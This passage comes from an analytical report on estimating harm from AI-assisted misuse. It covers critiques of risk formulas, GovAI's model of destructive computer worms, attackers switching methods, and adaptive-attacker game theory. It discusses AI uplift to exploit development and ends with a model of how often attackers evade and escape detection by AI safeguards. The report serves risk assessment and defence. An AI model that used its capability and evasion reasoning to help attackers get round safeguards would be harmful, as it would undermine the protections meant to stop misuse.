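A copula can't represent this sequence. It can make high profits and many attacks occur together in a simulated year, but it can't make one year's profits attract new gangs the next year. That would take a model that runs from year to year, with assumptions about how fast gangs form and firms react. Krys concedes that one fixed number of attempts per actor doesn't capture these dynamics well, and thinks the models' biggest drawback at present is probably that they are static.

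The critic lists further effects that could change the total. Attackers may use up the easiest targets, and governments or companies may intervene drastically if losses start to look very high. Defenders may use the same AI to find flaws in their own software, although this could backfire if they fix the flaws too slowly. AI may also make new kinds of attack possible. He thinks an estimate that accounts for all such effects, even informally, will be much more accurate than one that leaves some out to keep the process easy to inspect.

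### Cox's critique of the terrorism formula

Security analysts had a similar argument years earlier about threat × vulnerability × consequence, the formula that the AI version comes from. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that methods built on the formula can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most. His examples included a framework that the US Department of Homeland Security used to protect important infrastructure.

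One of his objections is that the formula omits correlations among its terms, which can reverse the ranking of targets. In an invented example, terrorists are equally likely to attack either of two sites. Site A is open to the public half the time. An attack there has a 90% chance of success when the site is open, and a successful attack does $90 million of damage. When the site is closed, the figures are 10% and $10 million. Average vulnerability is therefore 50% and average damage is $50 million, so the formula gives an expected damage of $25 million per attack. At site B, an attack always has a 60% chance of doing $60 million of damage, so the expected damage is $36 million. The formula ranks B above A, but the true expected damage at A is $41 million.

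The correlation can also be negative, for example because owners guard their most valuable buildings best. If attacks on site A succeeded 10% of the time when the damage would be $90 million and 90% of the time when it would be $10 million, the true figure would be only $9 million.

Cox also objected to treating the threat as a fixed number, because terrorists choose what to attack after seeing what the defender has done. He favoured a "two-level" model, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then uses those predictions to choose one.

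Suppose 80% of past attacks hit site 1, where an attack does $100 million of damage, and 20% hit site 2, where an attack does $90 million. Posting all the guards at either site would cut the damage from an attack there to $10 million, and posting half of them would achieve half that reduction.

| Guards | Expected damage if past targets predict future ones | Damage if the attacker picks the best target |
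|---|---|---|
| All at site 1 | $26 million | $90 million |
| Half at each site | $54 million | $55 million |
| All at site 2 | $82 million | $100 million |

An analyst who relies on past attacks would send all the guards to site 1, while one who expects attackers to respond would divide the guards among the sites. The same reasoning applies when attackers can change their method.

Ezell and colleagues, who defended the formula as a useful way to set priorities, objected that its critics relied on toy examples and hadn't shown that their own methods would work for real terrorism. The critics answered that even a small counterexample disproves a general claim. They are right about the logic, so the formula can't be a safe rule for every case. But a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula gets real rankings wrong. That depends on how strongly the terms are correlated and how uncertain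 they are, which an analyst has to find out case by case.

Haimes (2011), in *On the Complex Quantification of Risk*, still aimed to quantify terrorism risk but treated the threat and the condition of the target as interdependent. He recommended measuring vulnerability through the changing states of the system under attack rather than as one fixed property. For a computer network, these states might include which software is up to date and whether anyone is watching for intruders.

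Two-level models also have a weakness, because they assume that attackers are well informed and choose sensibly. Righetti cites research that found many lone terrorists to be incompetent and prone to operational mistakes, and other sources that found terrorists in general to be not very strategic. For such people, attackers' past behavior may be a better guide than their best possible response. The assumption fits ransomware gangs better because they depend on their profits.

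### Asking for the total instead

The critic would instead describe a new AI model to experts in detail before its wide release and ask them to estimate the median yearly damage. Experts who know how criminals and firms behave can then allow for reactions that a fixed chain leaves out. They can also use everything they know about the AI model, while SaferAI's panel had to work from tasks in two benchmarks. The critic doubts, for instance, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's Mythos Preview reveal much about its likely effect. Krys agrees that relying on two benchmarks is probably the current approach's main limitation, and says SaferAI is working on adding cyber ranges, incident records and other evidence.

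Krys defends narrow questions by reporting that experts in SaferAI's workshops found them easier to reason about and agreed more readily. He also points to a standard textbook on eliciting probabilities, which cites three studies from 1988 to 1996 as evidence that breaking up a question gives better answers. He admits that the studies are old and may not apply to AI risk, and that combining the answers in a simple formula may lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gained.

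The critic thinks it is a bad idea to prefer narrow questions because experts agree on them more easily. If experts agree about every factor but disagree about the total, some of them must disagree with how the analyst combined the factors. Reporting only the agreed factors and the analyst's own product would hide that disagreement. Krys replies that the experts may instead have had different scenarios in mind. A narrow question makes it easier to get them all to imagine the same attack, so any remaining differences are more likely to be about its probability.

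SaferAI's pilot gives Krys some support. Two of its seven experts misread what they were supposed to estimate even though the question concerned a single step, and a question about total damage leaves more room for such misunderstandings. Krys grants that averaging over the experts' different interpretations might be an advantage, because together they would cover more of the ways events could unfold, but SaferAI hasn't tested this.

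His other argument is that a total doesn't show where the risk comes from. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorist attack within five years at 50%. That figure doesn't show whether they expected many plots with poor prospects or a few with good ones, which would call for different defences. Experts could explain their reasons in words, but a model with explicit factors makes it easier to find where two of them differ. They may still disagree, however, and Righetti notes that Bunn and Mueller used similar models but reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism.

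The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. The critic wants experts to explain their predictions, with explicit calculations where these help, and would use answers to narrow questions as evidence. He objects to treating the formula's result as final. Righetti's eleven expert reviewers estimated every factor and saw the figure the model calculated from their answers, but they were free to give a different final figure.

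The critic suggests asking experts directly for a median, but expected harm is a mean. In the lognormal example, correlation tripled the mean and left the median unchanged, so experts could account for every link between the factors and still give an answer that doesn't reflect the increase. Asking for the whole range of possible losses, including the chance of very large ones, would avoid this problem.

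Neither side has evidence that its method predicts losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks more accurately. Krys says SaferAI would like to use both methods and use the direct estimates to find where its models are unrealistic, but it has lacked the time and the money to pay experts. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* combines a factor-by-factor model with a pilot survey of experts and forecasters.

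## Computer worms: capability, willingness and damage

SaferAI left computer worms out of its nine cyberattack models. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next. A single release can reach hundreds of thousands of computers, so the yearly harm depends mostly on whether a large attack happens at all. GovAI's model, by John Halstead and Luca Righetti (2026), covers worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. It multiplies three factors for each class of attacker:

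expected yearly damage = capability × willingness × damage per attack

Capability is the chance that an attacker in the class could build and launch such a worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one attacker in the class would launch it if able. Damage covers only economic losses, such as lost revenue and cleanup costs.

### Two attacks from one leak

An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it works without the victim clicking on or opening anything, lets the attacker run code on the machine remotely, gives at least administrator-level control, and works against more than ten million systems. A worm with such an exploit can spread unaided and do serious damage to the machines it infects.

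Halstead and Righetti think that developing an elite exploit is much harder than all the other work of making a destructive worm. Their main evidence is the history of EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency spent nearly a year developing. Hackers stole it and published it in April 2017. North Korea's WannaCry worm used it in May, and Russia's NotPetya worm used it in June. WannaCry and NotPetya are the only worms after 2008 in Halstead and Righetti's dataset of major attacks, which runs to 2023.

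Market prices also suggest that ordinary hackers can't produce elite exploits. If they could, the extra supply would soon push the price down, yet brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one.

Another possible explanation for the 2017 attacks is that the leak made the attackers more willing rather than more capable. Russia probably had exploits of this quality already and may have been saving them for espionage. A leaked exploit would soon be useless anyway, so Russia lost little by using it in a worm. Halstead and Righetti are unsure which explanation is right, but point out that under either one, elite exploits must be scarce even for states.

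The leak also gave everyone EternalBlue, yet no hobbyist or criminal gang released a comparably destructive worm in the following months, before most users had installed Microsoft's fix. Even the North Korean team made serious mistakes. WannaCry contained a "kill switch", a web address that stopped most of the damage once a researcher registered it, and its faulty payment system brought in only about $250,000. So the work beyond the exploit is also hard, at least at short notice. Halstead and Righetti's rough estimates of the labour behind WannaCry, excluding the exploit, range from 3 to 25 person-months.

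### Who could and who would

The model has five classes of attacker, based on the same RAND scale that SaferAI used. The table gives Halstead and Righetti's central estimates assuming no further progress in AI, with their ranges in brackets.

| Class | Number | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | About 1 million | About 0% | 1% (0.1–2%) | 99% (98–100%) |
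| Professional hackers working alone | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1% | 8% (1–20%) | 85% (70–100%) |
| Groups of about ten professionals | 100–1,000 | 6% (1–10%) | 33% (5–60%) | 4% (2–5%) |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 | 33% (5–60%) | About 100% | 4% (2–5%) |
| Leading states such as the US, China and Russia | About 5 | 95% (90–100%) | About 100% | 3% (1–5%) |

Capability in the formula is the product of the two middle columns. Willingness replaces the attempt rate used in other factor chains, such as Righetti's bioterrorism model. The rate of bioterrorism attempts is hard to observe because so few people try. Willingness is conditional on being able to succeed, so an analyst can estimate it by looking at who made worms in periods when they were easier to make.

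Worms were easier to make between 1998 and 2005. Individual hackers launched several that spread very widely, including ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million computers. Some of these hackers wanted to prove their skill, and others apparently wanted to cause destruction. Email filters and regular security updates later made such attacks much harder. Halstead and Righetti conclude that hobbyists stopped launching worms because they no longer could, and that among a million hobbyists someone would almost certainly try again. But most of the early worms did not destroy data, so they are better evidence of willingness to cause disruption than of willingness to cause lasting damage.

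Criminal groups have reasons not to launch a major worm. A worm that spreads indiscriminately attracts the police of many countries and may infect computers in the country that shelters the group. The Ukrainian group behind the Conficker worm of 2008 never used it for a major attack because its wide spread had drawn too much attention. Collecting small ransoms from thousands of victims is also more work than extorting a few rich ones. These concerns might not deter terrorist groups, but none is known to have launched a major worm.

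States also have better options than releasing worms. North Korea earned almost nothing from WannaCry but later stole up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange. NotPetya is the only destructive worm a leading state has released in about 26 years, which suggests a rate of roughly 4% a year. NotPetya also hit Russian companies, and Russia has not released another worm like it since. Halstead and Righetti have low confidence in their willingness estimates for the last three classes, since one or two past cases are too few to estimate a yearly probability precisely.

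### The damage from one worm

NotPetya is the best-documented case. Crosignani and colleagues (2023) added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies and estimated that those companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion in revenue, for a total of about $12 billion in today's money. This figure may be too high because rivals picked up some of the lost sales, or too low because it omits Ukraine, where three quarters of the infections occurred. Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $10 billion for NotPetya and, with less confidence, $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry.

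Both worms could have done far more harm. The researcher triggered WannaCry's kill switch after about seven hours, when the number of infections was doubling every 1.2 hours. Russia designed NotPetya to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti tried several ways of estimating the cost of a worst-case version in 2017:

| Method | Damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling for another 8 hours | $210 billion |
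| WannaCry keeps doubling for another 13 hours | $3.9 trillion |
| The world loses the same share of GDP (0.5%) that Ukraine's finance minister said NotPetya cost his country | $408 billion |
| The world has to replace 5% of its computers at $500 each | $25 billion |
| Scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's, with about 30 to 73 million computers encrypted | $85–193 billion |

The doubling calculations are the least credible, because a worm runs out of new machines to infect and defenders start disconnecting theirs. Damage also grows more slowly than infections, since a company that has lost 10% of its computers may already have had to shut down. Halstead and Righetti therefore think a worst-case worm in 2017 would have cost about $100 billion. Security has improved since then, so they treat $150 billion as a rough upper limit today.

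They give the lower limit as $10 billion when discussing damage but use $1 billion when calculating the risk from the panel's answers. If the limits mark a 90% interval and the uncertainty is lognormal, the median damage is $39 billion with the $10 billion limit and $12 billion with the $1 billion limit. The means are closer, at about $54 billion and $39 billion.

### From the factors to a yearly probability

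To check their estimates, Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters. They invited 33 people and ran two waves. The first, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents: 13 superforecasters and eight experts, two of whom answered a shorter version. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17 respondents, only four of whom were experts. The experts were easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report.

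The estimates of capability and willingness come from the second wave, so each expert median below is based on four people's answers. The table multiplies the medians in the order exploit × rest of the worm × willingness, and leaves out hobbyists because their contribution is close to zero.

| Class | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone professionals | 0.1% × 8% × 85% = 0.01% | 0% × 0% × 85% = 0% | 0.5% × 7% × 99% = 0.03% |
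| Groups of ten | 6% × 33% × 4% = 0.08% | 1% × 5% × 60% = 0.03% | 25% × 50% × 90% = 11% |
| States such as North Korea | 33% × 100% × 4% = 1.3% | 27% × 55% × 57% = 8.5% | 70% × 95% × 18% = 12% |
| Leading states | 95% × 100% × 3% = 2.9% | 94% × 98% × 35% = 32% | 95% × 99% × 5% = 4.7% |
| At least one attack in a year | 4% | 38% | 26% |

The bottom row uses the formula

P(attack) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

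where pᵢ is the probability for class i. The formula multiplies together the chances that each class does not attack, which gives the chance that nobody does, and subtracts the result from one. Simply adding the classes would count years with two attackers twice.

Halstead and Righetti then multiply this probability by the damage from one attack, so the model covers only the first major worm of the year. They leave out later worms partly because a first attack changes the odds of a second in ways they could not estimate. It might frighten companies into improving their security, as the worms of the early 2000s did, or it might inspire imitators. They also argue that developers' safety policies exist mainly to prevent sudden disasters that happen before society can react. The omission matters little when attacks are rare. But if the chance of at least one attack in a year rose to 90%, and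 attacks occurred independently, there would be 2.3 a year on average, and the model would include fewer than half of them.

Halstead and Righetti report broad agreement on the size of the risk, meaning that the medians usually lie within a factor of ten of each other. The highest probability in the table is nine times the lowest, just within that range. Two attacks since 2009 suggest a probability of 13% a year, but both followed the same leak, and counting them as one event gives about 6%.

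The groups agree much less about where the danger comes from. Leading states account for about four fifths of the experts' total, because the median expert thought there was a 35% chance that a leading state would be willing. The superforecasters put that chance at 5% and attributed most of the danger to gangs and states like North Korea. Halstead and Righetti say the main disagreements are over the willingness of states and the capabilities of middle-ranking attackers. Some experts gave states such as North Korea a 1–5% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit, while others said more than 50%. But the medians differ most on the willingness of ten-person groups, which Halstead and Righetti put at 4% and the median superforecaster at 90%.

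### A quarter of lone hackers

The AI scenario assumes a hypothetical study, completed in late 2025, in which help from the most advanced AI models enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. These hackers are the lone professionals in the tables. By default, Halstead and Righetti assume the models are open-weight and have no safeguards. Their formula for the added damage also leaves out any benefit to defenders.

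In this scenario, the model adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack, with wide uncertainty around that estimate.

Making the exploit easier to develop would not produce such an increase by itself. If the chance that lone professional hackers can develop an elite exploit rises to 25% and Halstead and Righetti's other central values stay the same, the yearly probability of an attack rises only from 4.2% to 5.8%, because 92% of the time these hackers still could not write the rest of the worm. If AI removed that obstacle as well, the probability would reach 25%. With the experts' median estimates, an easier exploit alone would add nothing, because the median estimate of lone hackers' chance of completing the other tasks was 0%.

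The result therefore depends heavily on whether an AI system that can develop exploits can also help write worms. Halstead and Righetti think it probably could, because both tasks draw on general coding ability. Several respondents also inferred from the test result that AI would be helping gangs and states. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the hypothetical study would not test either.

The model could also greatly understate the risk from large groups of weak attackers, which is where AI might matter most. For simplicity, it treats everybody in a class as equally capable, so a capability of 2% means a 2% chance that the whole class can make a worm. But in the AI scenario, some members of a class succeed and others fail. Suppose 2% of lone professionals could make a worm with AI and 100 of them were willing to release one. If ability and willingness are unrelated, the chance that at least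 one of the 100 is able is 87%. The model would give about 2%, because its willingness factor is the probability that at least one person is willing, which can't exceed 100% however many are. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate factor for the number of actors might have been better.

### Asking about the risk directly

In the first wave, Halstead and Righetti also asked the panel for the overall risk, in case the model itself was wrong. They asked two questions, each with and without the AI scenario.

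| Median answer for 2026 | Without further AI progress | In the AI scenario | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, experts | About 12% | 41% | 3.5 |
| The same, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% | 3 |
| Expected damage from all worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 |

The answers about probability fit the model fairly well. Halstead and Righetti convert the experts' baseline probabilities into expected damage of $2.4 billion a year from a first attack, and the superforecasters' into about $1 billion. Multiplying by the ratios in the table gives increases of about $6 billion for the experts and $2 billion for the superforecasters, both within the model's range of $1 billion to $10 billion.

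This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the respondents had all read the same 16-page briefing, an abridged early version of the report without its probabilities. Halstead and Righetti had also adjusted several of their capability estimates to roughly match the panel's.

The answers about total damage are much higher, and Halstead and Righetti find the baseline figures implausible. Worms have cost only about $1 billion a year since 2009, while the panel expected $10 billion or more even without better AI. But seventeen years of records are weak evidence about the likelihood of very rare disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone contributes $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Rejecting that estimate requires an argument that such a disaster could not happen, which Halstead and Righetti make in their analysis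 of worst-case worms.

The panel's totals are also means, while the model's headline figures are simulation medians, the same mismatch as in Righetti's bioterrorism results. Multiplying the panel's yearly probabilities from the second wave, 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters, by a mean damage of $39 billion gives about $15 billion and $10 billion, the same as their direct answers. The match is partly luck, since some of the respondents changed between waves and the direct question covered all attacks. Still, it suggests that much of the gap comes from comparing means with medians.

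Both methods support a severalfold increase in risk under the AI scenario more strongly than they support any dollar figure. The survey also covered safeguards and early access for defenders, which the median respondents expected to reduce the risk.

### After Claude Mythos

Halstead and Righetti asked the first-wave panel when AI would pass the 25% test. The report's summary gives a median forecast of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, though a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, Halstead and Righetti now call these forecasts conservative, meaning that AI may pass the test sooner.

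When the panel answered, AI models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. In an Anthropic test on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 on the same flaws. Anthropic also reports that Mythos developed an exploit that gives complete control of a machine without any action by the victim, but it works against FreeBSD, an operating system that runs on far fewer than ten million machines. None of the exploits Anthropic has described meets all four conditions for an elite exploit.

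The developer reported these results, which expert teams produced using very large amounts of computing power. They don't show what a moderately skilled hacker could do alone in three months. Measuring that would take an uplift trial. OpenAI's later account of Astra also doesn't cover how many hackers of a given skill would succeed with the model.

Halstead and Righetti do not consider the test met, because Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public without strong safeguards. It initially gave access to about 150 vetted organisations. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, with no safeguards, would meet the test. If so, publishing the weights of such a model could be enough, without any further advance at the frontier.

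Attackers might also manage without an elite exploit. Reviewers told Halstead and Righetti that a worm might combine several weaker exploits, or rewrite itself after release to get past defences. The model leaves out such worms, although they might become feasible earlier. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a prototype related to the second idea, run only in an isolated virtual environment. Scientific American reports that the prototype does not depend on a single weakness and can learn as it goes. This is a reason to doubt that elite exploits will remain the bottleneck they were in 2017, though it is not evidence about the 25% test.

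## Airport metal detectors and attackers who change method

A model of one kind of attack leaves out what the attackers would otherwise do. North Korea earned almost nothing from the WannaCry worm and later stole far more from a cryptocurrency exchange. An analyst who counted only worms would have seen harm fall. Some of the best-known evidence on attackers switching methods comes from aircraft hijackings.

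American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (Landes, 1978) found that hijackings fell substantially afterwards and that the authorities caught every hijacker between 1973 and 1976. Landes looked only at hijackings, so he could not tell whether people who would have hijacked a plane did something else instead.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied several methods of attack together. They used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and a statistical model called a vector autoregression, which predicts the number of each kind of attack from the earlier numbers of every kind. In simplified form, it is

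yₜ = a + A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₖyₜ₋ₖ + Bzₜ + eₜ

where yₜ lists the number of hijackings, kidnappings and so on in quarter t, and zₜ is 0 before a policy starts and 1 afterwards. B measures the policy's immediate effect on each kind of attack, the A terms carry effects from one kind to another over time, and eₜ is random variation.

Enders and Sandler found that hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, while kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions" (seizing a building and holding hostages) increased. They also found that some methods were complements, meaning they rose or fell together, so a policy against one can also reduce another.

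Pooled estimates from a review of five studies, reported by CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates crime-prevention measures, show that tighter airport security led to about 6.25 fewer hijackings per time period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The review found no statistically significant effect on the two combined. Enders also described a one-for-one shift from hijackings to other complex attacks, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*.

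These estimates are less certain than they look. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they probably count many of the same attacks. Hijacking also became riskier for hijackers in other ways at about the same time. Landes reports that between 1972 and 1974 courts gave convicted hijackers sentences averaging almost 30 years, and that after mid-1971 seven of 68 hijackers died during their attempts.

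Counting attacks also doesn't measure harm. Sandler found that when the United States fortified its embassies, terrorists attacked people outside them instead. According to NSF, the US science funding agency, there may have been fewer incidents, but the harm to people was greater.

### What the attackers would have done instead

Suppose an attacker chooses the method with the highest payoff:

payoff = success probability × value of success to the attacker − cost

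The attacker does nothing if no method has a payoff above zero. In this invented example, 40 attackers each carry out one attack a year.

| Method | Chance of success | Value to attacker | Cost | Payoff | Harm per success | Expected harm per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 10 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| New, without AI | 2% | 60 | 2 | −0.8 | 50 | 1 |
| New, with AI | 10% | 60 | 2 | 4 | 50 | 5 |

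Without AI, all 40 attackers use the old method and do 80 units of harm. With AI, they all switch to the new method and do 200. An analyst who models only the new method would report an increase of 200, but the net increase is 120, because the 80 units of harm from the old method disappear.

If some of the 40 would otherwise have attacked nobody, the net increase is larger:

net increase = n × (h_new − s × h_old)

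Here n is the number of attackers who take up the new method, s is the share of them who would otherwise have used the old one, and h is the expected harm per attack. The increase is 120 if s is 1, 160 if s is 0.5 and 200 if s is 0. A factor chain for a single method assumes that s is 0.

Switching can reduce harm, because attackers choose methods for their own payoff and the one they prefer may do less damage. If the new method did only 10 units of damage per success and everything else stayed the same, its expected harm would be 1 per attack. All 40 attackers would still switch, and total harm would fall from 80 to 40.

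The number of attackers who switch also need not be proportional to uplift. They prefer the new method only when its success probability exceeds about 8.3%, so an increase from 2% to 8% would cause nobody to switch, while an increase from 8% to 9% would cause all 40 to switch. Real attackers differ in their aims and skills, so the change would be more gradual, but an uplift trial on the new method can't measure how close they are to switching. Switching also depends on whether AI helps with the old method. If AI raised that method's success probability to 70%, its payoff would be 5, and everyone would stay with it.

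The same reasoning applies to blocking a method. If the police made the new method impossible, an analyst looking at that method alone would credit them with preventing 200 units of harm. They would prevent only 120 if the attackers returned to the old method. If the attackers found a third method with a payoff of 3.5 and an expected harm of 6, blocking the new one would raise total harm from 200 to 240. If every alternative had a payoff below zero, the attackers would give up and the police would prevent the full 200.

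### When attackers do not switch

Criminologists have found several cases in which attackers did not switch. Hsu (2011), in *Unstoppable?*, tested whether terrorists responded to three security measures by changing their weapons, targets or types of attack. The measures worked, in most cases without causing such changes. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested whether tighter security inside the United States after September 2001 sent attackers to American targets abroad, and found that it didn't.

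Protecting one target can also reduce attacks on others, an effect criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. This can happen because attackers may not know exactly what the authorities have protected, or because the measure may break up a group that would have used several methods.

Enders and Sandler found complements as well as substitutes, so these findings don't refute their work. How many attackers switch depends on how good their next-best option is. A kidnapping can win publicity or the release of prisoners much as a hijacking can, so it is a close substitute. Someone who hijacks a plane to reach another country has no such alternative. An analyst should therefore estimate s for each pair of methods rather than assume it is always zero or one.

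### From botulinum to sarin

A model that covers only biological attacks can misjudge a dangerous group that switches weapons, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did. The cult spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, according to figures that Righetti cites. It tried to make and spray botulinum toxin, but the attacks failed. It then used the nerve gas sarin, including on the Tokyo subway in 1995, where it killed more than a dozen people. The model would include the failed biological attacks but miss the deaths from sarin.

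Chemical and other weapons seem easier to acquire than biological ones. In the database that Righetti used for operational success, terrorists acquired a biological agent in 26 of 130 attempts, or 20%. Subtracting the biological cases from the totals leaves 237 successes in 451 attempts with chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or 53%. Both rates are probably too high, because researchers hear about successes more often than failures, but the gap fits Righetti's suggestion that attackers give up on biology partly because easier weapons exist.

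If he is right, the perseverance curve depends on attackers' circumstances. Attackers might persist longer if AI gave them early signs of progress in the laboratory, and give up sooner if AI also made chemical weapons easier to produce.

For an epidemic, subtracting the harm that attackers would otherwise have done barely changes the estimate. With Righetti's central values for STEM graduates with AI help, an attempt causes 11% × 33% × 20% × 2.5 million, or about 18,000, expected deaths. Even if every attacker would otherwise have carried out a bombing that killed 50 people, subtracting those deaths would lower the estimate by only 0.3%. So blocking AI help with epidemic viruses would still be worthwhile if everyone it stopped turned to explosives.

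Displacement matters much more to the attempt rate. Righetti doubles this rate for people without doctorates, which adds only about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide. Another database he cites lists about 21,500 terrorist attacks in Europe alone. If AI led even a small share of people already planning violence to try biology, attempts could rise by much more than he assumes. But many of these people belong to organisations or lack the money his model requires, so the number who could switch is unclear.

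### Criminals who change method

In cybercrime, subtracting the harm attackers would have done by other methods can matter a great deal, because many methods do similar amounts of damage. In SaferAI's small-firm scenario, each ransomware gang collects about $660,000 a year without AI. Suppose AI attracts five more gangs that each collect as much. The model's estimate of annual harm would rise by $3.3 million. But if each of those gangs had previously cost its victims $400,000 a year through email fraud, the net increase would be $1.3 million. Adding up separate scenarios gives the right total only if the experts also lower their estimate of how many people commit email fraud.

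Criminals appear to have changed method after British banks introduced payment cards with chips and PINs in the mid-2000s. Fraud in shops fell, while fraud using card details over the phone and internet rose. Some of that rise would have happened anyway because online shopping was growing, so the full increase overstates how much fraud moved from shops.

SaferAI's paired scenarios are weak evidence about whether a fraudster would take up ransomware. The estimates mostly came from simulated experts, who considered each scenario separately, and the pairs compared targets instead of methods. It would be better to track what the same criminals did before and after a new tool appeared, for example through police files or payment records.

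### Fixed probabilities and attackers who adapt

The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised a US government model of attacks with 28 biological agents. In that model, experts assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use. The reviewers thought this approach suits natural disasters but not attackers who watch a country's defences and look for weaknesses. They said the probability that an attacker chooses a particular action should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

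The National Research Council proposed three alternatives. The first represents the attacker's decision explicitly and calculates the best choice. In the second, the defender invests in visible defences, the attacker responds, and the defender uses the remaining resources to limit the damage. The third is a game between attacker and defender with randomly varying consequences. The reviewers did not reject probability in general, and they still wanted experts to supply facts about threats, resources and technology. They also advised the government not to use its model until it had fixed the problems, which included mathematical mistakes and needless complexity as well as the treatment of attackers.

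Brown and Cox (2011) argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that publishing an estimate can make it wrong. If experts rank five attacks by likelihood, a terrorist who reads the ranking might avoid the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they look too difficult. The third-ranked attack would then become the most likely.

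Another of their examples shows how past success rates can mislead a defender even if the estimate stays secret.

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

Each kind of attacker succeeds about twice as often with attack B as with attack A. If all of them switched to B, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%. But a defender who sees only the bottom row would protect against A and expect anyone who switched to B to succeed about a quarter as often.

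The example is less realistic than it looks. Elite attackers chose A a thousand times despite its lower success rate, so either A had some other advantage or the 11 attempts at B were unusually good opportunities. In the second case, B's success rate would fall if everyone switched to it. The warning still applies to AI, because a method's average success rate depends on who currently uses it and may not hold for newcomers.

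Brown and Cox also considered what attackers can find out before they act. In one of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one of them to 100,000 or from both to 200,000. If the attacker chooses B, protecting only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, and splitting the defences saves 480,000. But if the attacker can learn in advance whether B will work, and tries A when it won't, splitting the defences saves 576,000 and becomes the better choice.

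If the attacker can investigate both options, the chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, because there is a 28% chance that neither would work. Every attack that goes ahead now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. Brown and Cox describe this as the lowest risk to the defender, which is true of attempts but not of harm. AI that helped attackers recognise bad plans could likewise reduce the attempt rate while increasing expected harm.

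The Department of Homeland Security defended its modelling approach in a formal technical response to the reviewers (DHS, 2008). Ezell and colleagues also defended it, arguing that all probabilities, whether of terrorism or natural disasters, depend on what the estimator knows. They wanted intelligence analysts to take terrorists' knowledge into account when estimating the probability of an attack. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that this may be worse than useless when attackers know something the analysts don't.

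Ezell's position is reasonable for estimating expected harm, since analysts can average over what attackers might know. Brown and Cox have the stronger case on choosing defences, because a single average can hide that attackers will respond to the choice. They recommend *robust optimisation*, which means listing the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across that list.

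Models of AI misuse reflect only part of this advice. Righetti cites both critiques and follows related recommendations to keep the model simple, discuss the threat in words and include a range of expert opinion. But his attempt rates are still inputs, as are SaferAI's numbers of gangs and GovAI's estimates of willingness to release a worm. When experts predict that AI will attract more people to a method, a modest improvement would be to ask them what those people would have done without AI.

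## A safety case for safeguards: evasion, detection and interdiction

The estimates for epidemics, ransomware and worms mostly describe attackers who can use AI without restriction. Developers try to stop them, so an analyst also needs to know what share of attackers get help. Suppose attackers succeed 11% of the time with AI and 1% of the time without it, the same laboratory rates that Righetti uses for STEM graduates. If 20% of attackers obtain assistance, the average success probability is

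0.2 × 11% + 0.8 × 1% = 3%

Safeguards this effective would cut the uplift from ten percentage points to two.

The 20% depends on *evasion*, which means getting prohibited help despite the safeguards, and on *detection*, which means noticing the person who tries. If each try has a 5% chance of evading the safeguards, and each failed try has a 20% chance of leading to a permanent ban, an attacker who never gives up gets through with probability

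0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.05 / 0.24 ≈ 21%

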